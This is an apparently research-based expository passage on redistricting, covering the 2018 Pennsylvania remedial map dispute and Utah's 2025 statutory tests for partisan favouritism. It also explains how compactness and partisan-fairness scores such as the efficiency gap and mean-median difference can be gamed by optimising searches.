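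Turzai and Scarnati (2018), in *Brief of Respondents in Support of Proposed Remedial Congressional Districting Map*, pointed out that their new map split 15 counties, down from 28, and 17 municipalities, down from 68. They compared it with 500 maps that Jowei Chen, an expert for the challengers, had generated for the trial from nonpartisan criteria. Chen's maps split 11 to 16 counties and 40 to 58 municipalities. Turzai and Scarnati reported average scores of 0.41 on Reock and 0.30 on Polsby-Popper and said these were well within the range of Chen's maps. They also noted that their map did not force any sitting members seeking re-election to run against each other, and that it left 68.8 percent of residents in their existing districts. They objected that the court had published its full opinion only two days before the deadline.

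The challengers disputed the scores in the League of Women Voters of Pennsylvania's *Petitioners' Brief in Support of Proposed Remedial Plans* (2018), arguing that the leaders had calculated them by a different method from Chen's. Under Chen's method, which used latitude and longitude, the map's averages were 0.37 and 0.28. That made it less compact than all 500 of his maps on Polsby-Popper and 498 of them on Reock. The challengers were right that a comparison needs the same method on both sides, although latitude and longitude are a poor basis for ranking districts by Reock.

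A mapmaker who has to keep the number of split counties low can also game that count by splitting the same few counties several times. The leaders' map cut its 15 split counties into 35 pieces and divided Montgomery County among four districts.

Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, hired the mathematician Moon Duchin to evaluate the map. In *Outlier analysis for Pennsylvania congressional redistricting*, Duchin (2018) agreed that it was more compact than the 2011 map and had fewer county and municipal splits. She then built an ensemble of maps using a program that started from the leaders' map and moved one precinct at a time across a district boundary. The program accepted a change only if the districts remained contiguous, had populations within 1 percent of equality, were at least as compact overall as the leaders' districts, and split counties no more than the leaders' districts did. A typical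 run took about a billion steps.

She measured partisan skew mainly by subtracting the Democrats' median vote share across the districts from their mean share. If votes shifted evenly across the state, Republicans could fall short of half the vote by this gap and still win half the seats. The leaders' map had a gap of about 4.6 percentage points, and only about one map in two million had a larger one.

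A theorem by Maria Chikina, Alan Frieze and Wesley Pegden turns that fraction into a probability. Suppose someone picks a map at random from all those that meet the criteria and starts a random walk from it. The chance that the starting map is among the most extreme fraction ε of the maps on the walk is at most √(2ε). With ε at one in two million, that limit is one in a thousand. Duchin therefore put the chance of such a skew without partisan intent at under 0.1 percent.

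The seat counts supported the same conclusion. Based on votes in the 2016 U.S. Senate race, which the Republican won by 50.7 to 49.3 percent, Democrats would have carried four of the 18 districts. Using statewide election results from 2008 to 2010, Chen expected Republicans to win 12 districts, a result that none of his 500 maps produced. Using results from 2012 to 2016, he expected them to win 11, which happened in 0.6 percent of his maps.

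Duchin's evidence was weaker when she required only compactness, without the condition on counties. The skew was still statistically significant with votes from the 2010 Senate race, but not with the 2016 votes or a combination of the two. She thought the larger set of possible maps needed longer runs. The court had asked for intact counties as well as compact districts, so the stricter comparison seems the right one. Her ensemble also did not account for incumbents or the old district lines, both of which the leaders mentioned in defence of their map. Those considerations might explain some of the skew, but keeping most residents in the districts of an illegal gerrymander also helps preserve that gerrymander.

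Wolf rejected the map on 13 February. Associated Press (2018) reported that three statistical tests on the website PlanScore all found a Republican skew, though two found it slightly smaller than under the existing map. Pennsylvania House Republicans, in *Governor's Blatantly Partisan Map Fails to Meet Court Criteria for Redistricting*, accused Duchin of mathematical errors in counting split municipalities. They also noted that Wolf's 2014 votes would have carried nine of the 18 districts on the leaders' map and 11 on the map he proposed. Wolf had won that election by almost ten points, so his carrying only half the districts is weak evidence that the leaders' map was fair. The court imposed its own map later that month.

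### Writing the whole calculation into law

A legislature could put every computational choice in the statute, and Barnes and Solomon's recommendations read like a first draft of one. They recommend specifying how to treat islands and holes, and using a map projection that distorts distances by less than 1.25 percent. The boundaries should come from a common, nonpartisan source at the best available resolution, and anyone who offers a score should publish the code used to compute it. Rules like these would have prevented the argument over whether Pennsylvania's map scored 0.41 or 0.37.

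Naming a formula does not fully define compactness, because the same formula can be calculated in different ways. The Schwartzberg score, for example, is usually defined as a district's perimeter divided by the perimeter of a circle with the same area. Duchin explains that Maptitude, the leading redistricting software, uses a substitute for the perimeter that Joseph Schwartzberg proposed in the 1960s, when computers could not yet measure perimeters reliably. One district in Wolf's map scores 2.49 by the usual definition and 2.29 in Maptitude.

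The statute must also say how to combine the districts' scores, and each method can be exploited. If the law limits the total perimeter, a mapmaker can contort small urban districts while barely changing the total. The Second District in the Pennsylvania leaders' map, in Philadelphia, accounted for less than 1 percent of the combined perimeters of all 18 districts. Doubling its perimeter would have cut its Polsby-Popper score from 0.39 to about 0.10 but raised the total by only 0.9 percent. A limit on cut edges makes it easier to contort rural districts instead, because a line through large rural precincts separates fewer pairs of neighbouring precincts than an equally long line through a city.

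If the law uses a map's average compactness score, good districts can offset a terrible one. Two districts with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two with 0.5 each. Duchin averaged the reciprocals of the scores for this reason. Taking the reciprocal of that average gives 0.18 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

A complete definition also gives an optimiser an exact target. Pietro Belotti, Austin Buchanan and Soraya Ezazipour developed programs that maximise the Polsby-Popper score exactly. *Finding Regions of Maximum Circularity in Plane Geometric Graphs* (2026) describes these as mixed-integer second-order cone programs, which can find either the single district with the best possible score or the set of districts with the best average. "Mixed-integer" means that some variables must be whole numbers, here 1 if a precinct belongs to a district and 0 if it does not. A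 district's area and perimeter are sums over those choices. If y stands for the reciprocal of the score, the definition becomes P² ≤ 4πAy, and the solver minimises y. This inequality is a second-order cone constraint, which standard solvers can handle. Unlike hill climbing, which stops at a map that no small change improves, an exact method proves that no better map exists, if it finishes.

In principle, then, a law could require the most compact map and leave the mapmaker no discretion. But the legislators drafting it could compute the most compact map under each candidate definition of compactness, then enact the definition that produced the map they liked best. The most compact map might also favour a party without anyone intending it. Duchin expected even a politically neutral map of Pennsylvania to tilt towards Republicans because of where people live.

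A law that sets only a minimum compactness score is easier to exploit, because the same kind of program can treat the minimum as a constraint and search for the map that gives one party the most seats. Barnes and Solomon accept that even a well-specified standard may pass unreasonable districts, and they want any legal standard to leave room for challenges.

### Training a formula on people's judgements

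Kaufman and colleagues went back to the idea that people know a compact district when they see it. They suspected that compactness has several dimensions, which would explain why the formulas conflict, but that people still share an understanding of it. They asked people to rank districts from most to least compact, because the usual method, showing two at a time, had given unreliable answers. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rankings from a district's geometric features alone.

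The model in *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness* predicted with high accuracy how judges and public officials responsible for redistricting evaluated compactness. According to the paper's summary, the wider study also included expert witnesses, law professors, students and paid online workers. The researchers released scores for 18,215 state legislative and congressional districts, along with software that scores any shape. In Virginia, where a new commission had to draw compact districts, VPAP's *Quiz* (2021) let the public compare their perceptions of compactness with the model's scores.

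This captures what "compact" means in ordinary use better than any single formula does. If people from such different backgrounds largely agree, a court has some reason to treat their shared judgement as the meaning of the word. An advocate also has less room to choose a convenient formula, provided the law names this one.

But the model learned from people's rankings of particular districts, and a search program can propose shapes unlike any of them. With public software, a mapmaker could score millions of candidates and keep those that the model rates much more highly than a person would. The model's inputs are still geometric measurements, so resolution and projection may affect them. Barnes and Solomon (2020) expect problems of this kind with any measure.

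A commission could guard against such shapes by asking a new group of people to rank the districts on the finished map. This would catch a district that the model wrongly rated as compact, but not Alexeev and Mixon's Wisconsin maps, because people who see only the outlines would have no reason to object to districts with straight sides.

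## Searching for extreme maps that pass four fairness scores

Compactness formulas ignore votes, so a map of compact districts can still give one party nearly every seat. Researchers have therefore proposed scores based on election results. Most of these give each map a single number, and their proponents treat a value near zero as a sign that neither party has an unfair advantage. A legislature could set an acceptable range and reject any map whose score falls outside it.

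A search program can treat such a limit as one more constraint. In *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric*, Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett (2024) tested how much protection the limits would give. They held a score within its limit and searched, as a gerrymanderer would, for the map that gave one party the most seats.

### The four scores

The *mean-median difference* is party A's median vote share across the districts minus its mean share, and a positive value supposedly indicates an advantage for A. Duchin used this score in Pennsylvania, but she subtracted the median from the mean.

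The *efficiency gap* is party B's wasted votes minus party A's, divided by the number of votes cast. A party wastes every vote for a losing candidate, and every vote for a winning candidate beyond half the district's total.

The mean-median difference and the efficiency gap are easy to calculate for the nine-precinct grid if each precinct casts one vote. Under the row plan, A's vote shares are 2/3, 2/3 and 0. Its median share is 0.67 and its mean is 0.44, so the mean-median difference is 0.22. In each of the top two districts, A wins by two votes to one and wastes half a vote, while B wastes one. In the bottom district, B wastes one and a half. In total, B wastes 3.5 votes and A wastes 1, so the efficiency gap is 2.5/9, or 0.28. Under the corner plan, A's shares are 1, 1/3 and 0, so the mean-median difference is −0.11. A wastes 2.5 votes and B wastes 2, so the efficiency gap is −0.06.

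To compute the *declination*, an analyst plots the districts from left to right in increasing order of B's vote share, evenly spaced, with each at the height of that share. One line runs from the average position of the districts B lost to the point at 50 percent where B's losses end and its wins begin. A second line runs from that point to the average position of the districts B won. If B loses narrowly and wins by huge margins, as it would after packing and cracking, the second line is much steeper than the first. The score is the difference between the two lines' angles, in degrees, divided by 90. The first and second lines rise at 27 and 72 degrees on the row plan, and at 72 and 45 degrees on the corner plan.

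| Score for party A | Row plan (A wins 2 of 3) | Corner plan (A wins 1 of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-median difference | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| Efficiency gap | 0.28 | −0.06 |
| Declination | 0.50 | −0.30 |

On this tiny map, all three scores agree about which party each plan helps, but none of them uses the districts' locations. *The Geography and Election Outcome (GEO) Metric* (Campisi, Somersille and colleagues, 2021) shows why location can matter, using two imaginary states with ten districts each. In both, party P wins four districts with 61 or 62 percent of the vote, narrowly loses four with 46 percent, and gets 10 percent in the other two. The efficiency gap is zero in both states. In one state, the four narrow losses border P's safe districts, so slightly different lines could have turned some of them into wins. In the other, the narrow losses lie together at the far end of the state, where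 P has few voters to spare nearby.

The *GEO metric* counts the losses that a party could plausibly have avoided. A program goes through the districts the party lost, starting where the party is strongest in the surrounding area. It swaps vote shares with neighbouring districts until the party has exactly 50 percent, if two limits allow it. A safe win must stay at 55 percent or above, and the party's share in a neighbouring district may not drop more than one standard deviation below the average for that district's own area. The party's score is the number of lost districts that reach 50 percent. P scores 3 in the first state, while in the second the metric shows no advantage for either party.

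Each party has its own GEO score, so Ratliff and colleagues subtracted one from the other and divided by the number of districts to get a single *GEO ratio*. They did this only to make the comparison possible. All three researchers had helped create the GEO metric, and its creators recommend looking at the two scores separately.

### Ten random redraws at a time

The search method, called *short bursts*, comes from Cannon, Goldbloom-Helzner and colleagues (2020), in *Voting Rights, Markov Chains, and Optimization by Short Bursts*. They wanted maps with as many majority-Black districts as possible, because, before *Callais*, challengers under the Voting Rights Act usually had to show that a state could have drawn more of them. The method has four steps:

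1. Start from any map that meets the basic conditions, such as contiguous districts of roughly equal population.
2. Make ten random changes in a row. Each one merges two neighbouring districts and divides the combined area again, and the program accepts it whether or not the score improves.
3. Compare all the maps in this burst and keep the one with the highest score. If several tie, keep the latest.
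4. Start the next burst from that map, and repeat thousands of times.

A burst can pass through several worse maps on the way to a better one, which ordinary hill climbing can't do. It can't drift far, because after ten changes the program goes back to the best map found in the burst.

Cannon and colleagues tested short bursts on Louisiana's House of Representatives, which has 105 districts. Random redrawing typically produced about 13 majority-Black districts, and the best map in each of ten runs of 100,000 steps had between 18 and 21. The enacted map had 28. The researchers also tried a biased random walk, which accepts every change that doesn't lower the score and some that do. On average, these runs didn't reach 28, while short bursts found maps with up to 33.

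Bursts of ten steps worked best, but anything from five to 25 did about as well. The method doesn't show that a better map is impossible, and Cannon and colleagues use "maximum" to mean only the highest score they could find. They recognised that people could use the method to gerrymander, but were confident that comparing such a map with an ensemble drawn under the state's own rules would reveal it as an outlier.

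### How many seats each limit allowed

Ratliff and colleagues used bursts of ten to maximise the number of seats one party would win. They chose six states with different political geographies: Massachusetts, Michigan, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Texas. Each has a congressional map and a map for each chamber of its legislature, making 18 maps. They used one past statewide election per state to represent voters' preferences. For each map and party, they planned ten runs of 5,000 steps under each limit, plus ten runs with no limit on any score.

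The limits came from Nicholas Stephanopoulos and Eric McGhee, who introduced the efficiency gap and suggested that a map be presumptively invalid if its gap exceeds 8 percent. The gap can run from −0.5 to 0.5, so 0.08 is 16 percent of its maximum. Ratliff and colleagues used 16 percent of the maximum as the limit for every score, giving ±0.08 for the efficiency gap and mean-median difference and ±0.16 for the declination and GEO ratio.

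The table shows the most seats each party won on the 36-district Texas congressional map. For each limit, it also shows the number of tested maps on which that limit reduced a party's highest seat total.

| Score limited | Texas: most Democratic seats | Texas: most Republican seats | Maps with a lower Democratic maximum | Maps with a lower Republican maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 34 | – | – |
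| Mean-median | 16 | 34 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Efficiency gap | 13 | 30 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Declination | 13 | 31 | 12 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| GEO ratio | 13 | 31 | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

Some totals are below 18 because the researchers couldn't find a starting map within the limit. In Massachusetts, for example, none of the random congressional maps gave Republicans a seat, and the declination is undefined when one party wins every seat.

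The mean-median limit was almost useless, making a difference only to Democrats on Pennsylvania's congressional map, where it lost them one seat out of 11. The other three limits often had a large effect, especially on Republicans. In Pennsylvania's lower chamber, Republicans could win 145 of 203 seats with no limit or with the mean-median limit, but only 130 with a limit on the GEO ratio, 123 with one on the efficiency gap and 120 with one on the declination.

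Under every limit, the Democrats' maximum was 98 seats in that chamber and 27 of 50 in the upper chamber. For both chambers, Ratliff and colleagues found maps that each gave Democrats the maximum with all four scores in bounds, so requiring a map to pass all four tests wouldn't have lowered it.

These Pennsylvania maps are less clearly unfair. In the election the researchers used, the 2016 U.S. Senate race, Democrats won 49.3 percent of the two-party vote, and the map with 98 Democratic seats gives them 48 percent of the chamber. That map is extreme compared with other possible maps, because Democrats are concentrated in cities and ordinary maps give them fewer seats. But it is close to proportional, and someone who thinks seats should roughly match votes might say it deserved to pass. The Texas map with 34 Republican seats is a better example of gaming, since it gives Republicans 94 percent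 of the seats in a state where Democrats can win 16 under a different map.

The searches used votes from elections between 2014 and 2018, and a map that yields 34 seats with one year's votes may not do so with the next year's. Some of the extreme maps would probably also be unlawful because of the rules the searches used. Congressional districts could differ from the ideal population by 5 percent, whereas Duchin's Pennsylvania ensemble allowed only 1 percent. State legislative districts could differ by 12 percent, because the program often got stuck at 10 percent, which Ratliff and colleagues give as the legal limit. The search method favours compact districts, but the researchers added no compactness requirement and no rule about counties.

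The searches may also have missed the true maximum. In three cases, a search with a limit found one more seat than the search without any, which would be impossible if both had found the best map. Runs for the Massachusetts lower chamber also got stuck, and some settings there had as few as two complete runs. When a search finds 34 Republican seats with the mean-median difference in bounds, that map exists. But when a search under the efficiency-gap limit finds only 30, a better optimiser might find 31 or 32. The study is therefore stronger evidence that maps can pass a test than that a test would limit a determined mapmaker.

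### Why the mean-median difference misses extreme maps

The mean-median limit of ±0.08 was so generous that the Pennsylvania leaders' 2018 map would have passed easily, although Duchin had found its score extreme. But a stricter limit wouldn't have helped much. When Ratliff and colleagues searched for Democratic seats in Texas without any limit, they found maps with a mean-median difference of about −0.003 that gave Democrats from 8 to 16 seats.

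If turnout is equal everywhere, a party's mean share across districts is its statewide share, which is the same for every map. The median depends only on the middle district, or the middle two. A mapmaker can therefore satisfy the limit by keeping the median close to the statewide share, and has a lot of freedom with the other districts.

*Bounds and Bugs* (DeFord and Veomett, 2025) gives examples with invented elections. In one state, a party gets 47 percent of the vote in five districts, 51 percent in one and 74.8 percent in five. In another, it gets 47 percent in one district, 51 percent in five and 71.6 percent in five. In both states its overall vote share is 60 percent and its median district share is 51 percent, so the mean-median difference is −0.09. By this measure, both maps are equally biased against the party, although it wins six of the 11 seats in the first state and ten in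 the second.

They found similar problems with *partisan bias*, a related score that Utah has written into law. Redistricting software calculates it as half the difference between the proportion of districts where a party's vote share is above its own average and the proportion where it is below. Suppose a party averages 60 percent over ten districts and wins nine of them. If it has 37 percent in one district, 61 in eight and 75 in the last, nine districts are above its average and the partisan bias is 0.4. If the shares are instead 49, 59 and 79 percent, nine are below its average and the bias is −0.4. The party has the same votes and seats in both cases, but its huge apparent advantage becomes a huge apparent disadvantage because eight safe districts moved by two points.

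DeFord and Veomett also proved that, with equal turnout, a party with at least half but less than three-quarters of the vote can win any share of the seats from half to all of them while both scores are a perfect zero. Unequal turnout allows even more combinations of vote share and seat share.

The proof uses invented votes, and real voters might not be distributed so conveniently. DeFord and Veomett therefore ran short-burst searches on the same 18 maps that Ratliff and colleagues used. On every map, more extreme seat totals did not bring more extreme values of either score. On Oklahoma's congressional map, the average scores even moved in the wrong direction as a party won more seats. The two studies share an author, a method and much of their data, so they aren't independent confirmation.

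However, DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues had already reached similar conclusions with ordinary random maps in *Implementing partisan symmetry* (2020). They generated 100,000 congressional maps for Texas using votes from the 2012 Senate race. Most of the maps that were best for Democrats counted as Republican gerrymanders under the mean-median difference. Duchin, who had relied on this score in Pennsylvania two years earlier, co-wrote the paper.

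### Were these scores meant to count seats?

Defenders of the mean-median difference and partisan bias can object that these tests apply the wrong standard. Both scores are based on *partisan symmetry*, the idea that each party should win the same share of seats for the same share of votes. They compare how a map would treat the two parties if their vote shares were swapped, and a map can be symmetric in this sense while giving one party a great many seats.

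Suppose a party's shares in five districts are 51, 53, 55, 57 and 59 percent. It wins every seat with 55 percent of the vote. The mean and median are both 55, and two districts are above the mean and two below, so both scores are zero. The map is symmetric, because if opinion swung ten points against the party everywhere, the other party would win every seat with the same 55 percent.

I think the objection is correct about what the scores measure, but it doesn't make them suitable as a test for gerrymandering.

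A legislature whose party can count on 55 percent of the vote would gladly adopt this map, since the other party benefits from the symmetry only if it gains ten points. Jonathan Katz, Gary King and Elizabeth Rosenblatt, who defend partisan symmetry, describe gerrymanderers as trying to maximise their party's share of seats. Public bodies have also treated these scores as protection against such efforts. According to DeFord and Veomett, Princeton researchers advised Michigan's redistricting commissioners to minimise the mean-median difference, and a bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed in 2021 listed it among the possible measures of partisan fairness.

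In *The Essential Role of Statistical Inference in Evaluating Electoral Systems*, Katz, King and Rosenblatt (2021) made the more technical objection that their framework depends on statistical inference, which DeFord and colleagues had left out by using purely descriptive measures. In a *Rejoinder* (2021), they added that these critics had not answered any of their corrections. Better inference would presumably estimate more reliably how a map would behave if votes changed, but the five-district map would still pass, because a perfect estimate would confirm that it is symmetric.

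Some advocates would restrict the test to places where either party could win. DeFord and colleagues quote a 2007 article in which Bernard Grofman and King suggest using it only in states where each party gets between 40 and 60 percent of the vote. This would exclude Utah, where Republicans had 71.55 percent in the 2016 Senate race. Of 100,000 random Utah maps, 5,734 gave Democrats one of the four seats, their best available result. The mean-median difference was positive for Republicans on all of them, so by that score they counted as Republican gerrymanders. The restriction would still include Texas, where Republicans had 58 percent in the 2012 race, and the five-district example.

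### What a tighter limit would cost

The efficiency gap, declination and GEO ratio do become more extreme as a party wins more seats, so tighter limits on them would rule out more extreme maps. This is easiest to see with the efficiency gap, which, with equal turnout, equals a party's seat share minus twice its vote share, plus one-half. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) derives the same formula with the signs reversed. Once the votes are fixed, limiting the gap is the same as limiting the number of seats.

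This also makes the score sensitive to small changes in the vote. In a state with ten districts, a few votes in one close race can move the gap by 0.1, which is more than the distance from zero to the proposed limit. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* suggests reporting the range of gaps for results close to the actual one. It also notes that lawyers have offered a large gap as a warning sign of a gerrymander rather than as proof. The gameability study is weaker evidence against that use, because a court that treats the score as one piece of evidence can still reject a map that passes.

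A fixed limit would also affect states differently. Ratliff and colleagues generated 20,000 random maps for each of their 18 cases. For Texas's congressional districts, the efficiency gap ranged from about −0.1 to 0.075, with positive values favouring Democrats. For Pennsylvania's lower chamber, it was never positive. Requiring scores close to zero might therefore exclude most ordinary maps in Pennsylvania. Centring the permitted range on ordinary maps instead would openly allow one party a larger advantage than the other.

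Choosing a sensible band requires an ensemble, and anyone who has an ensemble can count seats instead. Ratliff and colleagues found that the efficiency gap, declination and GEO metric classified each enacted map the same way as the seat count did. The mean-median difference flagged three maps that were ordinary by the other scores and failed to flag Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map, which the state's supreme court had struck down. Duchin used an ensemble with stricter rules to test a different map, so these results don't refute her finding, but they are a reason to give more weight to the seat counts than to the mean-median result.

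Ratliff and colleagues recommend the GEO metric as a quick first check for people who can't build an ensemble, because it doesn't assume symmetry and it identifies specific districts to examine. Their own searches don't show that it is harder to game. Republicans won more seats under the GEO limit than under the efficiency-gap limit on 14 of the 16 maps where both applied, though different limits might have reversed this.

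A small efficiency gap can also conflict with other criteria. Ratliff and colleagues give the example of Missouri, where a reform called for both a small efficiency gap and competitive districts, which could not be achieved together. Alexeev and Mixon proved that a conflict with compactness is sometimes unavoidable. They consider three requirements:

- Every district has roughly the same number of voters.
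- No district's squared perimeter exceeds some fixed multiple of its area, which amounts to a minimum Polsby-Popper score.
- When the parties are nearly tied statewide, the efficiency gap stays at least a little below its maximum of one-half.

However loosely a court sets these limits, some arrangement of voters leaves no map that meets all three. The proof uses a hypothetical state made of tiny squares, each with slightly more A voters than B voters. Every whole square inside a district adds to A's lead, so B can win a district only if the boundary cuts through many squares to pick out B's voters. A compact district has a short boundary, and when the squares are small enough, it cuts through too few of them to change the result. A therefore wins every compact district. Nearly half the voters support B and all their votes are wasted, while A wastes almost none.

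Alexeev and Mixon illustrate this with 64 squares of nine voters each, five for A and four for B. An algorithm that ignores votes divided the state into five districts with Polsby-Popper scores above 0.70. A won all five, and the efficiency gap was over 0.38. They then drew five districts by hand to reach B's voters, which reduced the gap to about 0.02, but the least compact district scored only 0.12. *Compact majority-minority districts almost never exist* (2024) applies similar reasoning to districts meant to give a minority group a majority. When the group is spread through the population, the boundary must split a constant fraction of all the precincts.

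Real voters are not mixed this evenly. If one party's supporters all lived in the west and the other's in the east, compact districts with a small efficiency gap would be easy to draw. Alexeev and Mixon leave open where real states fall between these extremes. *Alleviating partisan gerrymandering* (2018) is encouraging because its tests produced maps with acceptable gaps, even though minimising the gap is very hard in the worst case.

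Massachusetts is probably the closest real case to the theorem's evenly mixed state. Republicans there are spread so uniformly that Democrats hold every congressional seat without any strangely shaped districts. Ratliff and colleagues found no congressional map with an efficiency gap within 0.08 of zero in a random run of 5,000 steps. Even when they searched for maps that maximised Republican seats, they found only one seat out of nine.

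## Utah's statutory test for partisan favouritism

In October 2025 Utah's Legislature turned two of these scores, partisan bias and the mean-median difference, into pass-or-fail tests for congressional maps. About a third of Utah's voters support Democrats, and many of them live close together in Salt Lake County. As a result, maps on which Republicans win all four of the state's seats usually pass, and maps with one Democratic seat usually fail.

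The tests replaced a vaguer standard that voters had approved. Proposition 4, a citizens' initiative passed in November 2018, banned maps that "purposefully or unduly" favour or disfavour a party, candidate or incumbent. It also ranked the neutral criteria that mapmakers must follow "to the greatest extent practicable". Equal population and federal law come first, followed in order by dividing as few municipalities and counties as possible, compactness, contiguity, communities of interest, natural boundaries and agreement with other kinds of district. Mapmakers may use partisan data to assess a proposed map but not to draw it. They must assess it using "the best available data and scientific and statistical methods, including measures of partisan symmetry". Voters can sue if they think a map breaks the rules.

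The Legislature repealed Proposition 4 in 2020 and in 2021 adopted a map that split Salt Lake County among all four districts. Voters and civic groups sued, and *Ruling and Order*, by the trial judge Dianna Gibson (2025), describes what followed. In 2024 the Utah Supreme Court held that the state constitution protects reforms of government that voters make by initiative. The Legislature can impair such a reform only for a compelling reason and must interfere no more than that reason requires. On 25 August 2025 Gibson struck down the 2021 map and the repeal, bringing Proposition 4 back into force.

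On 6 October the Legislature passed S.B. 1011, which contains the new tests, and then S.B. 1012, which enacted a replacement called Map C. Deseret News reported that S.B. 1011 passed 22–7 in the Senate and 55–18 in the House.

### The three calculations

The Utah State Legislature's *Redistricting Standards* (2025), the enacted text of S.B. 1011, bases every test on a *partisan index*. This is the average of the parties' vote shares in the last three elections for president, governor, attorney general, state treasurer and state auditor. An independent candidate's votes count toward a party in the index if the candidate first sought that party's nomination for the same election.

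The *partisan bias test* has four steps:

1. Calculate each party's statewide vote share from the index.
2. Find how far that share is from 50 percent.
3. Move the party's share in every district by that amount, so that the statewide vote becomes a tie.
4. Count the seats each party would win with the adjusted shares.

A map with an even number of districts passes only if each party wins exactly half of them. If the number is odd, the split must be as close to equal as possible.

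The *mean-median difference test* compares a party's statewide vote share with its median share across the districts. A map fails if the difference is "greater than a 2% deviation from the mean". Gibson took this to mean two percentage points. It could also mean 2 percent of the mean, which is 1.3 points for a party with 66 percent of the vote. Map C's difference was 1.45 points, so it passes on the first reading and fails on the second.

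The third test requires an ensemble of at least 4,000 maps. A program must generate them by *sequential Monte Carlo*, a method that builds many maps in parallel, step by step, and keeps discarding some and copying others so that the final set reflects the legal and geometric criteria. The analyst ranks the districts in each map from a party's worst to its best and averages the party's share at each rank across the ensemble. A map's *ranked marginal deviation* (RMD) measures its distance from those averages. For four districts the formula is:

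```
RMD = √( (d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄²) / 4 )
```

Here d₁ is the difference between the party's share in its worst district on this map and its average share in the worst district across the ensemble, d₂ is the same difference for its second-worst district, and so on up to its best. A map fails if its RMD is higher than that of 95 percent of the ensemble. Because the formula squares the differences, it measures how unusual a map is but not which party gains.

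S.B. 1011 uses this calculation twice. To judge whether a map *purposefully* favours a party, the analyst compares it with the whole ensemble. A map within the limit is lawful on this point unless challengers have clear and convincing evidence of partisan purpose, a higher standard of proof than Proposition 4 set. To judge whether a map *unduly* favours a party, the analyst first removes from the ensemble every map that fails the partisan bias test, which the statute calls culling, and then compares the map with the rest. No expert in the case testified to having run an ensemble analysis this way before.

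Under the statute's definition, a map unduly favours a party if it is asymmetrical, as measured by the partisan bias test and the culled ensemble, "and" fails the mean-median test. Read literally, this definition would clear a map that passed only the mean-median test, though Gibson treated partisan bias as the threshold test. The law also required courts to base any review of partisan favouritism in a congressional map on the outcomes of these three tests, so a judge could not rely on another method, even one they thought was better.

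### Four districts and a tied election

Suppose Democrats have 35 percent of the vote in a state with four districts of equal size. A mapmaker can keep the party's stronghold together or crack it:

| | Stronghold kept together | Stronghold cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic share in each district | 55, 30, 28, 27 | 38, 37, 33, 32 |
| Seats Democrats win | 1 | 0 |
| Shares after adding 15 points | 70, 45, 43, 42 | 53, 52, 48, 47 |
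| Seats Democrats would win in a tied election | 1 | 2 |
| Partisan bias test | fails | passes |
| Median share | 29 | 35 |
| Mean minus median | 6 | 0 |
| Mean-median test | fails | passes |

Democrats are 15 points short of a tie, so the analyst adds 15 points to their share in every district. On the first map, their stronghold goes from 55 to 70 percent, but the other three districts stay below 50. Democrats would win only one of the four seats in a tied election, so the map fails because it favours Republicans. On the second map, two districts go from 38 and 37 percent Democratic to 53 and 52. Each party would win two seats, so the map passes, although Republicans win all four with the votes people actually cast.

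A district has more than 50 percent after the shift only if it had more than 35 percent before. A four-district map therefore passes if exactly two districts are more Democratic than the state as a whole. A mapmaker can meet that condition by spreading Democrats over two districts that they still lose. The mean-median test also favours this spreading, because a strongly Democratic district leaves fewer Democrats for the middle two districts, which set the median.

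The tests don't rule out a Democratic seat. Democratic shares of 51, 36, 30 and 23 percent also average 35 percent. Democrats would win two districts after the shift, and the median is 33, so the map passes both tests even though Democrats actually win one seat. But the mapmaker has to find a district that is only 23 percent Democratic and another just above the state average, while following all the neutral criteria. Where Democrats are concentrated in one county, few maps will have that pattern.

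In 2020, DeFord and colleagues found a similar result among random Utah maps, and scholars now call it the *Utah paradox*. The efficiency gap, which in effect counts seats once the votes are fixed, ranks the two maps in the opposite order. It favours the Democrats by 5 percent on the first map and the Republicans by 20 percent on the second.

Culling similarly undermines the ensemble test. Suppose the average shares in an ensemble are 55, 30, 28 and 27, and most maps stay within a few points of them. The cracked map differs from these averages by 17, 7, 5 and 5 points, so its RMD is √(388/4), or 9.8 points, and it fails as an extreme outlier. But maps like the first one all fail the partisan bias test, so the analyst removes them. The remaining maps spread votes much as the cracked map does, so an RMD of 9.8 no longer stands out.

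The cracked map treats the parties alike when they have equal support, but Republicans have won every statewide race in the index for the past 25 years, nearly always by more than 20 points. Utah Democrats would therefore give up a seat now for two seats in an election that nobody expects. The test also assumes that every district would move by the same 15 points, and no recent election shows which voters would switch. Jonathan Katz, a leading defender of partisan symmetry, testified for the Legislature. On cross-examination, he acknowledged having written, in an article with co-authors, that where one party is sure of a statewide majority, symmetry's promise to the other party "seems empty".

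Measures of partisan favouritism can give very different results for the same map. Utah's 2021 map, which split Salt Lake County four ways, had a partisan bias of exactly zero. Yet Christopher Warshaw, a political scientist who testified for the challengers, found that its efficiency gap was among the most extreme in the country.

### Thousands of maps under the bias test

To find out how often this happens, Jowei Chen, whose maps had featured in the Pennsylvania case, generated 10,000 maps for the challengers. His program followed Proposition 4's criteria in their order of priority and used no partisan data. Every map had districts with exactly equal populations and three county divisions, the fewest possible. Of the 10,000 maps, 9,993 had one Democratic seat and seven had none.

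Only 11 of the 10,000 maps passed the partisan bias test. Five of those had a Democratic seat, and the other six had four Republican seats. Chen ran the same test on two sets of maps that the Legislature's side had used. One came from the ALARM Project, a group of political scientists affiliated with Harvard, and the other from Sean Trende, an elections analyst who advised the Legislature and drew Map C.

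| Source of the maps | Maps with one Democratic seat that passed | Maps with no Democratic seat that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | 5 of 9,993 | 6 of 7 |
| ALARM Project | 130 of 2,724 | 3,037 of 3,277 |
| Trende, first set | 6,734 of 60,399 | 34,143 of 39,601 |

In the ALARM set, about 5 percent of the maps with a Democratic seat passed, compared with 93 percent of the others. In Trende's set, the figures were 11 and 86 percent. The share of maps with a Democratic seat varies widely across the three sets, but in each set the test removed most of those maps and kept most of the others.

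Even fewer of Chen's maps passed the mean-median test. Only six of the 10,000 had a difference of less than two points. Reading the statute's "and" literally would have helped very few of the maps, because at most 17 passed either the partisan bias test or the mean-median test.

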